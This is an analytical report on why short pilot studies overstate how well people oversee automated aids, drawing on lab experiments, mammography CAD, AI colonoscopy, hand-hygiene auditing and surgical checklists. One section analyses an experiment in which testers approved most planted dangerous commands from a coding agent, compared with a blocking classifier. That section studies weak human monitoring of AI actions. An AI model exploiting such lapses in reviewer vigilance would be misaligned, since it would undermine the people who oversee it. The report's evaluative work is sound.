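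Feedback seems to explain much of the contradiction. *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021) repeated the dot task online and analysed results from 51 people. As the share of blue dots dropped from 50% to 10%, people who were told after each answer whether it was right became less willing to call a dot blue, as in Wolfe's work. Those without feedback became more willing, as in Levari's. The reason may be that people without feedback notice only that they are saying "blue" less often and compensate, while people with feedback can see that most of their mistakes are now false alarms.

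In the equivalent experiment with shapes, participants who received feedback first kept their stricter threshold after it stopped. So a habit formed with feedback during a pilot might persist after the feedback ends, at least for a while.

Caruso and colleagues likewise found larger shifts in search tasks that gave feedback after every trial. They warn that such experiments may overstate how much rarity matters in workplaces where people seldom learn whether they were right. The opposite shift, towards reporting targets more readily, may not carry over to work either. In recent experiments on spotting road hazards and identifying cancerous blood cells, removing feedback prevented the rise in caution but did not reliably make people more willing to report a target. Rarer errors could therefore lead to more misses, more wrongful rejections or little change, depending partly on the feedback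 reviewers get.

### Identical tools with a "new" label

Pilots often include a survey asking whether staff like the tool. Ma, Hiniker and Wobbrock (2026), in *Quantifying the Novelty Bias when Evaluating Interactive Prototypes*, tested how much a label alone can change the answers. The 48 participants tried pairs of computer mice, keyboards, search engines and AI chatbots. The two items in each pair worked identically and differed only in cosmetic features, such as colour and font, and in whether they were labelled "old" or "new". The experimenters balanced the order, the labels and the cosmetic variants across participants, so a preference for one colour could not be mistaken for a preference for novelty.

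Up to 77% of participants preferred the version labelled "new". They rated the search engine up to 7.1% higher under that label. Chatbot ratings followed participants' preferences rather than the label, with the preferred version scoring up to 11.6% higher than the other. General enthusiasm for technology did not protect people from the bias.

The effects on performance were less consistent. People missed 9.7% fewer clicks with the "new" mouse, and their typing error rate was up to 7.2% lower with the "new" keyboard. Speed changed less, and participants did not work faster with the "new" search engine or chatbot. People may have been more accurate because they took slightly more care with a tool they believed to be new. Even so, an opinion survey in a pilot study is more exposed to this bias than a count of errors caught.

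The experiment tested how the expectation created by a label affects results. It did not follow people as they became familiar with a tool, so it supports only half of the novelty explanation, that apparent newness can improve results at the start. None of the tasks required people to catch a machine's mistakes, so the size of any effect on oversight quality is unknown.

### A dangerous command among harmless ones

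The largest of these experiments also most closely resembles how people now supervise AI. It concerns Claude Code, an AI agent from Anthropic that writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. In manual mode, a permission prompt shows the user a proposed command to approve or reject. Most commands are routine, but a bad one could delete files or send private data elsewhere.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. A research vendor recruited them for what they understood to be a coding study, and they worked in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm.

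The testers blocked the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. With a sample this large, chance alone would move that figure by only about two percentage points either way. The company also ran the same commands past its automated alternative, auto mode, in which a classifier (a program that sorts commands into acceptable and unacceptable) decides in place of the user. It blocked 937, or 89%. The published totals and overlaps are enough to fill in the whole comparison:

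| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| **Total** | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Testers caught few of the commands that the classifier missed. Of the 116 commands it allowed, testers blocked 6, or about 5%, well below their overall rate. Requiring both the classifier and a tester to approve each command would have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943.

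#### The fall from 17% to 5%

The testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat. If these figures are taken at face value, an evaluation that used only short sessions would have overstated later performance more than threefold. Even if testers had kept up the early rate throughout, about five in six dangerous commands would have got through.

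Each tester faced only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people and can't show that any individual got worse. The testers who reached 50 prompts may also have differed from the rest, perhaps by working faster, having longer tasks or letting the agent do more by itself.

Suppose, for example, that 60% of testers are careful, block 25% of dangerous commands and work too slowly to reach 50 prompts. The other 40% are hasty and block 5%. If the dangerous command appears early, while the full mix of testers is still present, they block it 17% of the time on average. After 50 prompts only the hasty testers remain, and the rate is 5%. These rates match both of Anthropic's figures, even though no tester in the example became less vigilant.

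Real testers surely don't divide so neatly, and selection could also have the opposite effect. If conscientious people were more likely to keep going for 50 prompts, each person's vigilance fell more steeply than the figures indicate. Placing the dangerous prompt at random would not fully solve this, because a session that ends after 30 prompts can't contain one at prompt 51. It would be fairer to look only at sessions longer than 50 prompts and compare testers who saw the dangerous prompt early with those who saw it late.

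If vigilance did fall, there could be several causes. By the fiftieth prompt, a tester has repeated the same action many times, seen the agent behave well, learned that dangerous commands are rare and probably become tired. These changes happen together, but an experiment could separate them by giving some testers a break, which should reduce fatigue and habituation, or by changing how the prompt looks, which should mainly reduce habituation.

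#### How far the block rate applies to other settings

The testers had little reason to care about the command, because they were not working on their own projects and it could not harm their work. In the checking rule from the theory section, the harm at stake for them was close to zero. A developer with years of work on the machine might read prompts more carefully and would know better which files matter, but one with a deadline might approve even faster.

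Knowing they were being evaluated probably didn't help these testers much either, because they had joined a coding study. If they guessed that the vendor was judging their speed, being watched may have made them approve more. The 17% figure is therefore a poor estimate for a pilot whose reviewers know their job is to catch errors, and it might be far too low.

Anthropic reports how many dangerous commands the testers blocked, but not how many harmless ones, so we can't tell how well they distinguished between the two. If testers rejected 3% of harmless commands, the rate at which Anthropic's ordinary users reject permission prompts, then blocking 5% of dangerous commands late in a session would be only slightly better than blocking at random. The same number is missing for the classifier, whose 89% score would be less impressive if it also stopped a lot of legitimate work.

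#### Anthropic's interest in the result

Anthropic sells Claude Code, and it published these results when it announced that auto mode would become the default for several of its subscription plans. The low block rate and its decline over a session support that decision. The low-stakes setting also favoured the product, intentionally or not, because the classifier's performance does not depend on having a personal stake in the outcome. The choice of clearly dangerous commands favoured it too, since Anthropic built the classifier to stop destructive and irreversible actions. Subtler mistakes, such as a harmless-looking command that does the wrong thing for the project, might have narrowed the gap.

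The experiment's strengths are its large sample, its use of an outside vendor to record decisions, and its overlap figures, which show where people and software both failed. The finding that most testers approved an obviously dangerous command in this setting is hard to dismiss. The decline and the comparison with the classifier need more caution. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that run a company's live services.

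### What hours can show about months

These experiments provide their strongest evidence about causes. Manzey and colleagues randomly assigned students to see an early failure or not, so the failure very likely caused the difference in their checking. The flight simulation showed that people can do the same monitoring job well or badly depending on what else they have to do. An organisation planning for routine use can reasonably act on both findings without knowing how large the effects will be in its own offices.

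The size of the effect is much harder to transfer from the laboratory to work. Most of the rare-target conditions that Caruso and colleagues analysed had targets on 2 to 5% of trials, about ten times the rate of cancer in breast screening. Larger drops in target frequency went with larger shifts, which suggests that the effect could be bigger at work, although the frequent feedback in many experiments points the other way.

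Laboratory participants also know throughout that someone is studying them. An experimenter can hide the study's purpose, as Anthropic's vendor did, but cannot easily show how people behave when no one is observing them. A session of a few hours also cannot include staff turnover or a reviewer who hasn't done the job unaided for five years. Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that effects like these usually develop over months and years, and that their weak evidence of skill loss may understate the real problem.

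If vigilance drops after 20 minutes or 50 prompts, it drops on the first day of a pilot, so the average from a five-week pilot already includes the decline. Such a decline makes the pilot misleading only if routine use makes it worse, for example through longer sessions or more competing tasks, or if people don't fully recover between sessions. Without full recovery, small losses could accumulate for months, and the pilot would capture only the beginning. None of these experiments followed anyone for weeks, so they don't show whether this happens.

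## Medical imaging aids: early trials and later routine use

Radiologists have used software to help them read screening mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) since the late 1990s, and cancer registries record which women were later diagnosed with breast cancer. Researchers can therefore count the cancers that radiologists missed as well as those they found.

The software of that period, called computer-aided detection or CAD, marked suspicious areas on the image. The radiologist then decided whether to recall the woman for more tests. Overseeing the software meant dismissing its false marks while still finding the cancers it hadn't marked. Researchers judged the results by sensitivity, the share of women with cancer whom the radiologist recalled, and specificity, the share of women without cancer whom the radiologist did not recall. Both measure the radiologist and the software together,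 so a poor result could come from poor oversight or a poor tool.

The US Food and Drug Administration approved CAD in 1998, but in 2001 American radiologists were still using it on fewer than 5% of screening mammograms. Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, began paying more for it in 2002. By 2008 radiologists were using it on 74% of Medicare screening mammograms.

### The early studies

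The best-known early result came from a 2001 study of 12,860 women by two radiologists, Freer and Ulissey. With CAD, the number of cancers they detected rose from 41 to 49, or 19.5%, and the share of women they recalled rose from 6.5% to 7.7%. That is about 20 extra recalls for each extra cancer detected. According to CancerNetwork, Freer told a radiology conference that no other new method had raised the detection rate by 20% at one time.

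The study used sequential reading, in which the radiologist reads the mammogram without help and records a verdict, then looks at the software's marks and records a final verdict. Researchers credit the aid with any cancer that appears only in the final verdict. The method is efficient because comparing two verdicts on the same mammogram removes differences between patients. But radiologists following this method don't withdraw a recall when the software marks nothing, so the aid can only add to the count of detected cancers.

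Having to record a first verdict before seeing the computer's marks also makes the radiologist examine the image properly. The approved instructions for CAD called for radiologists to read the image first in ordinary practice too, but nobody has to record a first verdict there. A busy radiologist can bring up the marks early, or feel reassured when an image has no marks and spend less time on it.

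Suppose a radiologist working alone finds 80 of 100 cancers, and the aid catches a fifth of those missed, bringing the total to 84. If the radiologist starts to rely on the aid and finds only 75 at first look, the aid catches 5 of the 25 missed and the total falls back to 80, the same as without the aid. A sequential tally, which counts the cancers added after the first look, would rise from 4 to 5, so the aid would look more useful even though the radiologist had got worse. This can happen even within a study, because the radiologist knows during the first look that the aid will be available afterward. A radiologist who wants to beat the software might instead look harder, which would make the aid look less useful.

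A larger sequential study found a much smaller gain. Nine radiologists at a community practice in San Francisco used CAD on more than 100,000 mammograms over 46 months. According to AuntMinnie's *Breast CAD put to the test in high-volume community practice*, the radiologists credited the aid alone with 9 of 341 cancers, an increase of less than 3%, and the overall detection rate didn't change. Chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap between this result and Freer and Ulissey's. Their data, which include only 49 cancers, are compatible with the aid accounting for about 9% to 29% of the cancers found, but even 9% is well above San Francisco's 2.6%.

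Fiona Gilbert's team tested a different use of CAD in England, where two people normally read each mammogram. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) describes a randomised trial of 31,057 women at three centres. Most of the women had their mammograms read both by two people and, separately, by one person with CAD. Of the 227 women in whom at least one method found cancer, double reading detected it in 199 and single reading with CAD in 198. Single reading with CAD led to slightly more recalls, 3.9% of women against 3.4%.

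Gilbert's trial is stronger evidence than a sequential tally because its comparison didn't depend on one reader's first look. In *Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading*, Swedish reviewers considered only this trial good enough to use in grading the evidence. But it compared CAD with a second reader. It did not measure the effect of adding CAD to a single reading, which is what hospitals were doing in the United States, where one radiologist usually reads each mammogram.

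### What happened in community practice

Joshua Fenton and colleagues examined ordinary American practice in two large studies. The first covered 429,345 mammograms from 1998 to 2002 at 43 facilities, seven of which adopted computer-aided detection. MDedge's *Computer-Aided Detection Cut Mammogram Accuracy* reported in 2007 that, after adoption, specificity at the seven facilities fell from 90.2% to 87.2% and biopsies rose by nearly 20%. Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, which could be due to chance, and the number of cancers found per 1,000 mammograms barely changed, from 4.15 to 4.20. Fenton's team estimated that radiologists would have to recall about 157 more women to find one more cancer, compared with about 20 in Freer and Ulissey's study.

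The second study, *Effectiveness of Computer-Aided Detection in Community Mammography Practice* (2011), covered more than 1.6 million film mammograms from 90 facilities. It again linked CAD to lower specificity and found no improvement in the detection of invasive cancer or in how early radiologists caught it.

The last large study in this series used digital images instead of film. Between 2003 and 2009, 271 radiologists at 66 facilities read 495,818 digital mammograms with CAD and 129,807 without it. Sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without, and specificity was almost identical. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 women either way. By the time these results appeared in 2015, CAD was costing American insurers and patients more than $400 million a year.

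The table compares readings with and without CAD in the three studies, after adjustment for differences such as the patient's age. An odds ratio above 1 means readings with CAD did better. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Mammograms | Odds ratio for recalling women with cancer | Odds ratio for not recalling women without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1998–2002, 43 facilities | 1.46 (0.81–2.63) | 0.68 (0.64–0.72) |
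| 1998–2006, 90 facilities, film | 1.06 (0.84–1.33) | 0.87 (0.85–0.89) |
| 2003–2009, 66 facilities, digital | 0.81 (0.60–1.10) | 1.02 (0.94–1.11) |

In the earliest data, radiologists using CAD raised many more false alarms and perhaps detected a few more cancers than those without it. In the latest data, CAD was associated with no increase in either. This pattern would appear if radiologists gradually learned to ignore the marks, and they had good reason to, since they saw nearly 2,000 false marks for every mark on a real cancer. But the studies also differed in facilities, software and image type, so the trend is only suggestive.

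Within each study, the researchers found no sign that results changed with experience. In 2007 some critics said that Fenton's team had not allowed for the time radiologists need to adjust to CAD, according to AuntMinnie's *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity*. But the team had repeated its analysis without each facility's first three months of use and found similar results, and it found no significant trend over time. In the study of digital mammograms, leaving out each radiologist's first year with CAD made no difference either. These checks are evidence against a large novelty effect that wore off in routine use, and suggest that the early promise had mostly disappeared by the time ordinary facilities started using the tool.

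#### Radiologists who read both ways

The most worrying result is that the 107 radiologists in the digital study who read some mammograms with CAD and some without detected a smaller share of cancers when they used it. Their sensitivity was 83.3% with CAD and 89.6% without it (odds ratio 0.53, 95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.97).

Reliance on the marks could explain this. In an earlier reader study, radiologists were less likely to act on certain visible lesions when CAD had not marked them. If this also happens in practice, CAD does harm when it fails to mark a lesion, and a sequential study would not record that harm.

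The comparison is weaker than it looks, though. It is a subgroup result, its confidence interval nearly reaches 1, and the researchers advised caution. Half of these radiologists used CAD for at least 93% of their mammograms, so relatively few readings were unaided. Those readings may also have come from different facilities or years, or from easier cases. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and time since the last mammogram, among other things, but the mammograms were not randomly assigned to be read with or without CAD.

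### Why the early and later results differ

Part of the gap comes from what each study measured. Freer and Ulissey counted the extra cancers they found with CAD after first reading each mammogram without it. Gilbert's team compared adding CAD with adding a second reader. The community studies compared mammograms read with CAD to different mammograms read without it. A tool could do well on the first two measures and still show no benefit on the third.

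The software may also have been too weak to help much, however carefully people used it. *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* describes a laboratory test in which 19 radiologists read 120 cases, including 31 cancers that earlier screening had missed. CAD marked the site of 16 of the 31 cancers, but it marked 82% of the cases without cancer. With CAD, the radiologists detected 42.1% of cancers instead of 32.2%, but wrongly recalled 23.9% of healthy cases instead of 16.9%.

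The formula for *d′* from the first section gives about 0.50 without CAD and 0.51 with it. The radiologists had become more willing to recall women but barely better at telling cancer from healthy tissue. The same calculation for the seven facilities in Fenton's first study gives about 2.15 before CAD and 2.13 after. In both settings, CAD seems to have moved the radiologists' criterion for recall, and they could have found more cancers without software by recalling more women.

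Case mix is harder to assess, but it probably doesn't explain the fall in specificity at the seven facilities that adopted CAD, because their patients changed little between the periods before and after adoption. Women at facilities that never adopted CAD were older than those at the adopting facilities and had denser breasts, which makes cancers harder to see.

#### The objection to the sensitivity figures

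In *Test Sensitivity in the Computer-Aided Detection of Breast Cancer*, Levman (2013) argues that Fenton's two studies measured sensitivity in a way that hides the benefit of CAD. Both counted a cancer as missed only if a doctor diagnosed it within a year of a clear mammogram. If the radiologist overlooked a slow-growing cancer that the next screening round would catch, the mammogram counted as a correct "no cancer" result.

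Levman gives the example of a centre that finds 800 cancers a year, while another 200 women receive a diagnosis after a clear mammogram. Its measured sensitivity is 800 ÷ 1,000, or 80%. If CAD then finds 100 more cancers, all of which would otherwise have gone undetected until the next screening round, measured sensitivity becomes 900 ÷ 1,100, or 81.8%. The centre has found 12.5% more cancers, but its measured sensitivity has risen by less than two percentage points. If the 100 overlooked cancers had originally been counted as misses, sensitivity before CAD would have been 800 ÷ 1,100, or 72.7%.

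The argument is sound, so a small or absent rise in sensitivity is poor evidence against CAD. But the flaw it identifies can shrink a real gain, not turn it into a loss, because in Levman's arithmetic measured sensitivity still rises when CAD finds more cancers. The flaw also doesn't explain the extra false alarms.

Levman recommends looking instead at how many cancers radiologists find in the first round with a new tool. Neither of Fenton's studies found a clear increase in the overall detection rate, nor did the later digital study, whose confidence interval ran from 16% lower odds of detection to 15% higher. That interval includes Levman's 12.5% but excludes Freer and Ulissey's 19.5%. However, the three studies cover more than the first round. A tool that finds cancers early leaves fewer to find later, so their figures may understate the initial gain.

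Levman also notes that CAD shifted detection towards ductal carcinoma in situ, early disease that has not spread into surrounding tissue. Finding it sooner could save lives, but many cases progress slowly or not at all. Fenton's second study found no matching improvement in the stage or size of invasive cancers.

Some results from routine practice favoured CAD. Diagnostic Imaging's *Breast screening trial favors computer-aided detection* (2008) describes an evaluation of nearly 250,000 mammograms, in which a single reader with CAD had higher sensitivity and a lower recall rate than double reading. A Spanish programme also found 16.2% more cancers after it replaced double reading with one reader and CAD, though chance could explain the rise. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *CAD with single reader works for breast screening, Spanish say*, the researchers did not attribute the increase directly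 to CAD. Readers may have looked harder under the new arrangement, or the women screened may have differed, and in either case a before-and-after comparison would make the increase look like an effect of CAD.

These findings took a long time to establish. In an editorial on Fenton's first study, the radiologist Ferris Hall supported larger trials but predicted that new technology might quickly make their results obsolete. When the digital study appeared, CAD had been on the market for 17 years, and the study's mammograms were at least six years old.

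### AI in colonoscopy

Colonoscopy provides a newer comparison between trials and routine use. The doctor moves a camera through the large bowel to find and remove polyps, some of which could become cancerous. AI software draws a box on the live video around anything that looks like a polyp. Researchers usually measure the adenoma detection rate, which is the share of patients in whom the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a common type of precancerous polyp.

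Trials have consistently shown a benefit from AI-assisted colonoscopy. *Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Colonoscopy for Polyp Detection* (Soleymanjahi et al., 2024) pooled 44 randomised trials and found a detection rate of 44.7% with AI and 36.7% without, a relative increase of 21%. Most of the additional polyps were small, so the effect on cancer deaths is less certain.

Results from routine use have been weaker. In *Lack of Effectiveness of Computer-Aided Detection for Colorectal Neoplasia*, Patel and colleagues (2024) pooled eight non-randomised studies with 9,782 patients. The detection rate was 44% with AI and 38% without. The pooled relative increase was 11%, with a 95% confidence interval from a 3% decrease to a 28% increase.

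The title claims more than these numbers support. The interval includes no benefit, but it also includes the 21% found in trials, so the studies of routine use can't show that the benefit disappeared. Individual results still give some reason to expect a smaller effect. Ladabaum and colleagues (2023) introduced AI at an American centre, changed little else, and found no improvement in detection. Doctors in routine use may also leave the software switched off, or stop responding to it after too many false boxes.

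#### Detection without AI after AI arrives

In *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied doctors' unaided performance before and after AI was introduced. The 19 experienced doctors worked at four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 as part of a trial. Afterwards, the date of the examination determined whether the doctor used AI. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

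The unaided detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 patients) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a difference of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The difference remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex.

This result concerns skill rather than complacency about the software's output. The AI was off during the colonoscopies that the researchers compared, so the doctors could not have been relying on its boxes or taking reassurance from their absence. If the AI caused the decline, its effect must have carried over into the doctors' unaided work. They could have become worse at recognising polyps, or less used to scanning the whole screen because software had been doing some of the searching. Either change would probably also make them worse at noticing polyps that the AI misses.

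Whether the AI caused the decline is much less clear. The study had no comparison group of hospitals that continued without AI, so anything else that changed that winter could have affected the results. Workload is an obvious possible cause. The centres' colonoscopies rose 74%, from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI, and tired or hurried doctors find fewer polyps even when they haven't lost skill. The patients may also have differed in ways that age and sex don't capture. Finally, three months is a short time for doctors who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies to lose much ability.

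The results with AI strengthen these doubts. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the 734 patients they examined with AI, also below the original 28.4%, though chance could explain that difference. If AI normally raises detection by a fifth, doctors with their old skills should have reached about 34%. Either the loss of skill was large enough to cancel the benefit of AI, or something else, such as workload or a change in patients, lowered detection both with and without AI. The second explanation seems at least as likely.

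Even so, the figures illustrate how a pilot could overstate an aid's value. Detection was lower in both groups than it had been before AI was introduced. An evaluator who looked only at the three months after introduction would miss that decline, see detection rates of 25.3% with AI and 22.4% without, and might conclude that AI was helping. If using an aid weakens unaided performance, a trial that alternates between aided and unaided work will make the aid look better than it is, much as a careless first look does in sequential reading.

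### AI-supported mammography

Today's mammography AI does more than mark images. In the Swedish MASAI trial, software marked suspicious areas and also scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10 (AusDoc, *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*). In the comparison group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI.

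*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reported the final results for 105,934 women. The main outcome was interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between screening rounds or within two years of the last one. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 without it, a 12% reduction. The confidence interval ran from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase, so the trial showed that AI-supported reading was not meaningfully worse on this measure but did not establish that it was better.

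The other results were stronger. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, while specificity was 98.5% in both groups, so detection improved without the increase in false alarms that had mostly accompanied it with the older CAD. Randomisation makes differences in case mix an unlikely explanation, and counting interval cancers per woman screened avoids the problem that Levman identified. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, radiologists found 29% more cancers with 44% less reading work.

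Evidence from outside randomised trials is also encouraging. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide Real-World Implementation of AI for Cancer Detection in Population-Based Mammography Screening*, followed 463,094 women in the German screening programme, where 119 radiologists could choose whether to use AI. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, and did not recall women more often when they used it. Letting radiologists choose could have biased the comparison, although the researchers adjusted for several differences. Still, these radiologists were doing their ordinary work at 12 sites, and the study did not find the large gap between early promise and routine use that had appeared with CAD.

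Neither study shows how the radiologists' performance changed over time. MASAI's two-year follow-up tracked which women developed cancer. Its published results do not show how the same radiologists performed after the trial ended, or how well they could still read without AI. The German study ran for less than two years and compared women examined with AI to women examined without it. It did not compare each radiologist's early and later work.

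Long-term changes in how radiologists read mammograms could matter more under MASAI's arrangement than under the old one. A 44% cut in reading work implies that almost nine in ten mammograms have only one reader, with no colleague to catch a lapse. That radiologist knows that the AI has given the image a lower score and that cancer is therefore unlikely. Under such conditions, people in laboratory experiments tend to demand more evidence before reporting a target. Many Swedish regions have already started using AI in screening. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, describes getting started as "a rather low bar" that mainly involves connecting the software to existing systems.

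A larger English trial, EDITH, began in November 2026. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) says it will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years. Fiona Gilbert, who ran the 2008 CAD trial, is one of its leaders. At least one radiologist will still read each mammogram, according to Zhang's (2026) report for the Xinhua news agency. Three years is long enough to compare the same readers' performance near the start and the end, if researchers record who read each image and whether that person had AI support.

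## What happens when extra staff, money and observers leave

A radiologist in a trial may have more time, help and attention than one in a busy clinic, and is often newer to the software. The imaging studies can't fully separate these differences. Other fields make it easier to isolate the effect of working conditions. Hospital staff clean their hands with an auditor present and, minutes later, without one. Surgeons adopted a safety checklist in an international study and later under a government mandate. American officials ran large trials of persuasion techniques that academics had mostly tested on small groups. Uber cut the crew of its self-driving test cars from two people to one, and about five months later one of the cars killed a pedestrian. Of these cases, only Uber's involved people overseeing an automated system, so the others apply to AI by analogy.

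### Hand cleaning in front of an auditor

Hospitals check whether staff clean their hands by sending someone to watch. Srigley and colleagues (2014), in *Quantification of the Hawthorne effect in hand hygiene compliance monitoring*, measured how being watched affects hand cleaning. For eight months, a tracking system in two hospital units recorded every use of soap and hand rub, along with the auditors' movements. Staff used dispensers within an auditor's sight 3.75 times an hour, up from 1.07 for the same dispensers the week before. They used dispensers that were out of sight at the same moment 1.48 times an hour.

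The rate was only 1.50 in the few minutes before auditors arrived, which suggests that the increase didn't come from auditors happening to visit at busy times. The rate rose only in hallways, with no significant change inside patients' rooms. Training and equipment can't have changed within a few minutes, so observation explains nearly all of the difference.

*Comparing human to electronic observers to monitor hand hygiene compliance*, a study of a Brazilian intensive care unit, recorded how often staff cleaned their hands and also how often they should have, which dispenser counts don't show. Sensors recorded staff cleaning their hands on 70.6% of the occasions that called for it when a human observer was present, and on 40.3% when there was no observer. The 40.3% figure comes from an upgraded system that ran around the clock, so part of the gap may reflect the time of day.

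Rahe, Exner and Kruse (2026), in *Validity of hand antisepsis adherence observations*, found a similar pattern in a German intensive care unit. A student openly watched staff on ten mornings and recorded 70% adherence. The researchers compared dispenser use on mornings with and without the student and estimated that unobserved adherence was 24% lower, at about 53%. But their own counts show a drop of a third, from 3.9 uses per patient per hour with the student there to 2.6 without, which suggests unobserved adherence was about 47%.

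The Brazilian and German figures imply odds ratios between 2 and 4, much larger than the 1.21 that McCambridge and colleagues found across health research. Being observed probably affects hand cleaning more than most behaviour because hand cleaning takes seconds, anyone can see it, and everyone knows what the auditor wants.

The German effect also disappeared as soon as the student left, which fits what theory predicts about observation. PSNet's summary of *Out of sight, out of mind* (2020) describes a short-lived effect that varied with the time and the auditor's location. More training probably wouldn't have closed the gap, since the German staff knew what to do and did it when watched. The observer's identity also seemed to matter. A well-known hygiene specialist had recorded 80 to 85% in the same unit over the years, so a pilot run by a respected senior colleague might inflate results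 more than one run by a junior researcher.

Staff can also get used to an observer who stays. In *How people respond to evaluation*, the World Bank economist Jed Friedman notes that observation effects on teachers and health workers seem to wear off rather quickly. A six-month pilot may therefore show less of the effect than a two-week one. Friedman distinguishes this from what he calls a "spotlight" effect, in which people respond to being in the group that gets the new treatment, perhaps from excitement or a wish to please the evaluators. A comparison group under equal observation would cancel out the observation effect but not the spotlight effect.

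Being observed probably makes people overseeing AI check more, as it did with hand hygiene, but the size of the effect may differ. Opening a source document or pressing "reject" is visible, like using a dispenser, and reviewers can easily do it more often when watched. Noticing an error is harder to do on demand, as the "looking-but-not-seeing" in the life-support simulation showed. Observation during a pilot could therefore inflate records of checking more than the share of errors caught.

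### A surgical checklist, used and ticked

Surgical teams use the World Health Organization's 19-item checklist before and after an operation to confirm details such as the patient's identity, the procedure and whether the patient has had antibiotics. Team members also introduce themselves by name and role. *A surgical safety checklist to reduce morbidity and mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) reports that deaths fell by nearly half after the checklist was introduced at eight hospitals in eight countries. Britain's National Health Service launched a national checklist programme within weeks of the paper's publication.

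From July 2010, Ontario required its hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical safety checklist. In *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014) used this to study 101 hospitals, comparing the three months before each hospital adopted the checklist with three months after.

| | Eight hospitals, 2007–2008 | Ontario, all operations | Ontario, inpatients only |
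|---|---|---|---|
| Patients or operations before | 3,733 | 109,341 | 42,681 |
| Patients or operations after | 3,955 | 106,370 | 41,652 |
| Deaths before | 1.5% | 0.71% | 1.71% |
| Deaths after | 0.8% | 0.65% | 1.58% |
| Complications before | 11.0% | 3.86% | – |
| Complications after | 7.0% | 3.82% | – |

Chance doesn't explain the gap. The odds ratio for death in Ontario was 0.91 (95% confidence interval 0.80 to 1.03), which is compatible with a worthwhile benefit but not with anything close to halving deaths.

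A lower starting risk doesn't explain it either. Ontario's overall death rate was low partly because about 60% of the operations were day cases. Inpatients started at 1.71%, slightly above the eight hospitals' rate, and theirs barely fell. (The Ontario figures also count deaths within 30 days after the patient had left hospital, so the two rates are not exactly comparable.)

A decline after early success doesn't explain this result either. The "after" period began three months after each hospital introduced the checklist, too soon for years of routine to have weakened it, and longer and shorter periods gave similar results.

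#### The case that Ontario never really used it

Supporters of the checklist replied that the Ontario study had measured whether boxes were ticked. Bryce Taylor and Richard Reznick, who had led the Toronto site of the 2009 study, wrote *I want the Safe Surgery Checklist to be used in my operation!* for Longwoods with two Scottish co-authors. They pointed out that nobody audited the hospitals' compliance reports. Taylor had been surgeon-in-chief at Urbach's institution, and recalled surgeons there who needed repeated reminders to take the checklist seriously. The four also thought three months was too early to judge, and cited American veterans' hospitals, where mortality fell 18% after at least a year of preparation.

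In PSNet's *In Conversation With… Lucian Leape, MD* (2015), Lucian Leape, a surgeon and pioneer of patient safety research, blamed a lack of support. He argued that the checklist is a way to make everyone in the room feel responsible for safety, and that Ontario's hospitals did not get the help this requires. The example he wanted to follow was a Michigan programme against bloodstream infections. Each hospital's chief executive had to sign a commitment to supervise the team, and the teams trained and collected data for five months before they began. He said he would ask a state legislature for $10 million to introduce this one practice properly.

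There is good evidence that records can overstate use. Ontario's hospitals reported using the checklist in 92% of operations in the spring of 2010 and at least 98% afterwards. *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?* reports on video of 45 gynaecological operations in a single operating room. Every team carried out the first two of the checklist's three stages, so a yes-or-no measure would have shown 100% use for those stages. But the teams completed only 47% of the individual items, while the patients' records showed 89%.

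#### The case that it never worked so well

In *Adoption of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (2014), Urbach and colleagues replied that few critics had considered the simpler possibility that the early studies overestimated the benefit. Earlier research suggested that even perfect care would prevent far fewer than half of surgical deaths, and many items on the checklist had been standard practice in North America for years. The early studies also compared patients before and after hospitals adopted the checklist, without a control group of hospitals that did not use it. Staff who knew about the study might have tried harder.

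Urbach and colleagues also tested whether enthusiasm mattered, assuming that keener hospitals adopted the checklist earlier. Early adopters did no better than late ones. This is weak evidence against the enthusiasm explanation, because 37 of the 101 hospitals started in the same month and a starting date is a poor guide to what happened in the operating room.

After a Dutch hospital made the checklist mandatory, the odds of death fell by 77% among patients whose teams completed every item, and did not fall among the rest. This doesn't prove that the checklist saved lives, because teams tend to skip it in emergencies, when patients are most likely to die anyway. Comparing AI outputs that a person checked with outputs that nobody checked would raise the same problem, because reviewers may skip the hard cases when they are busy.

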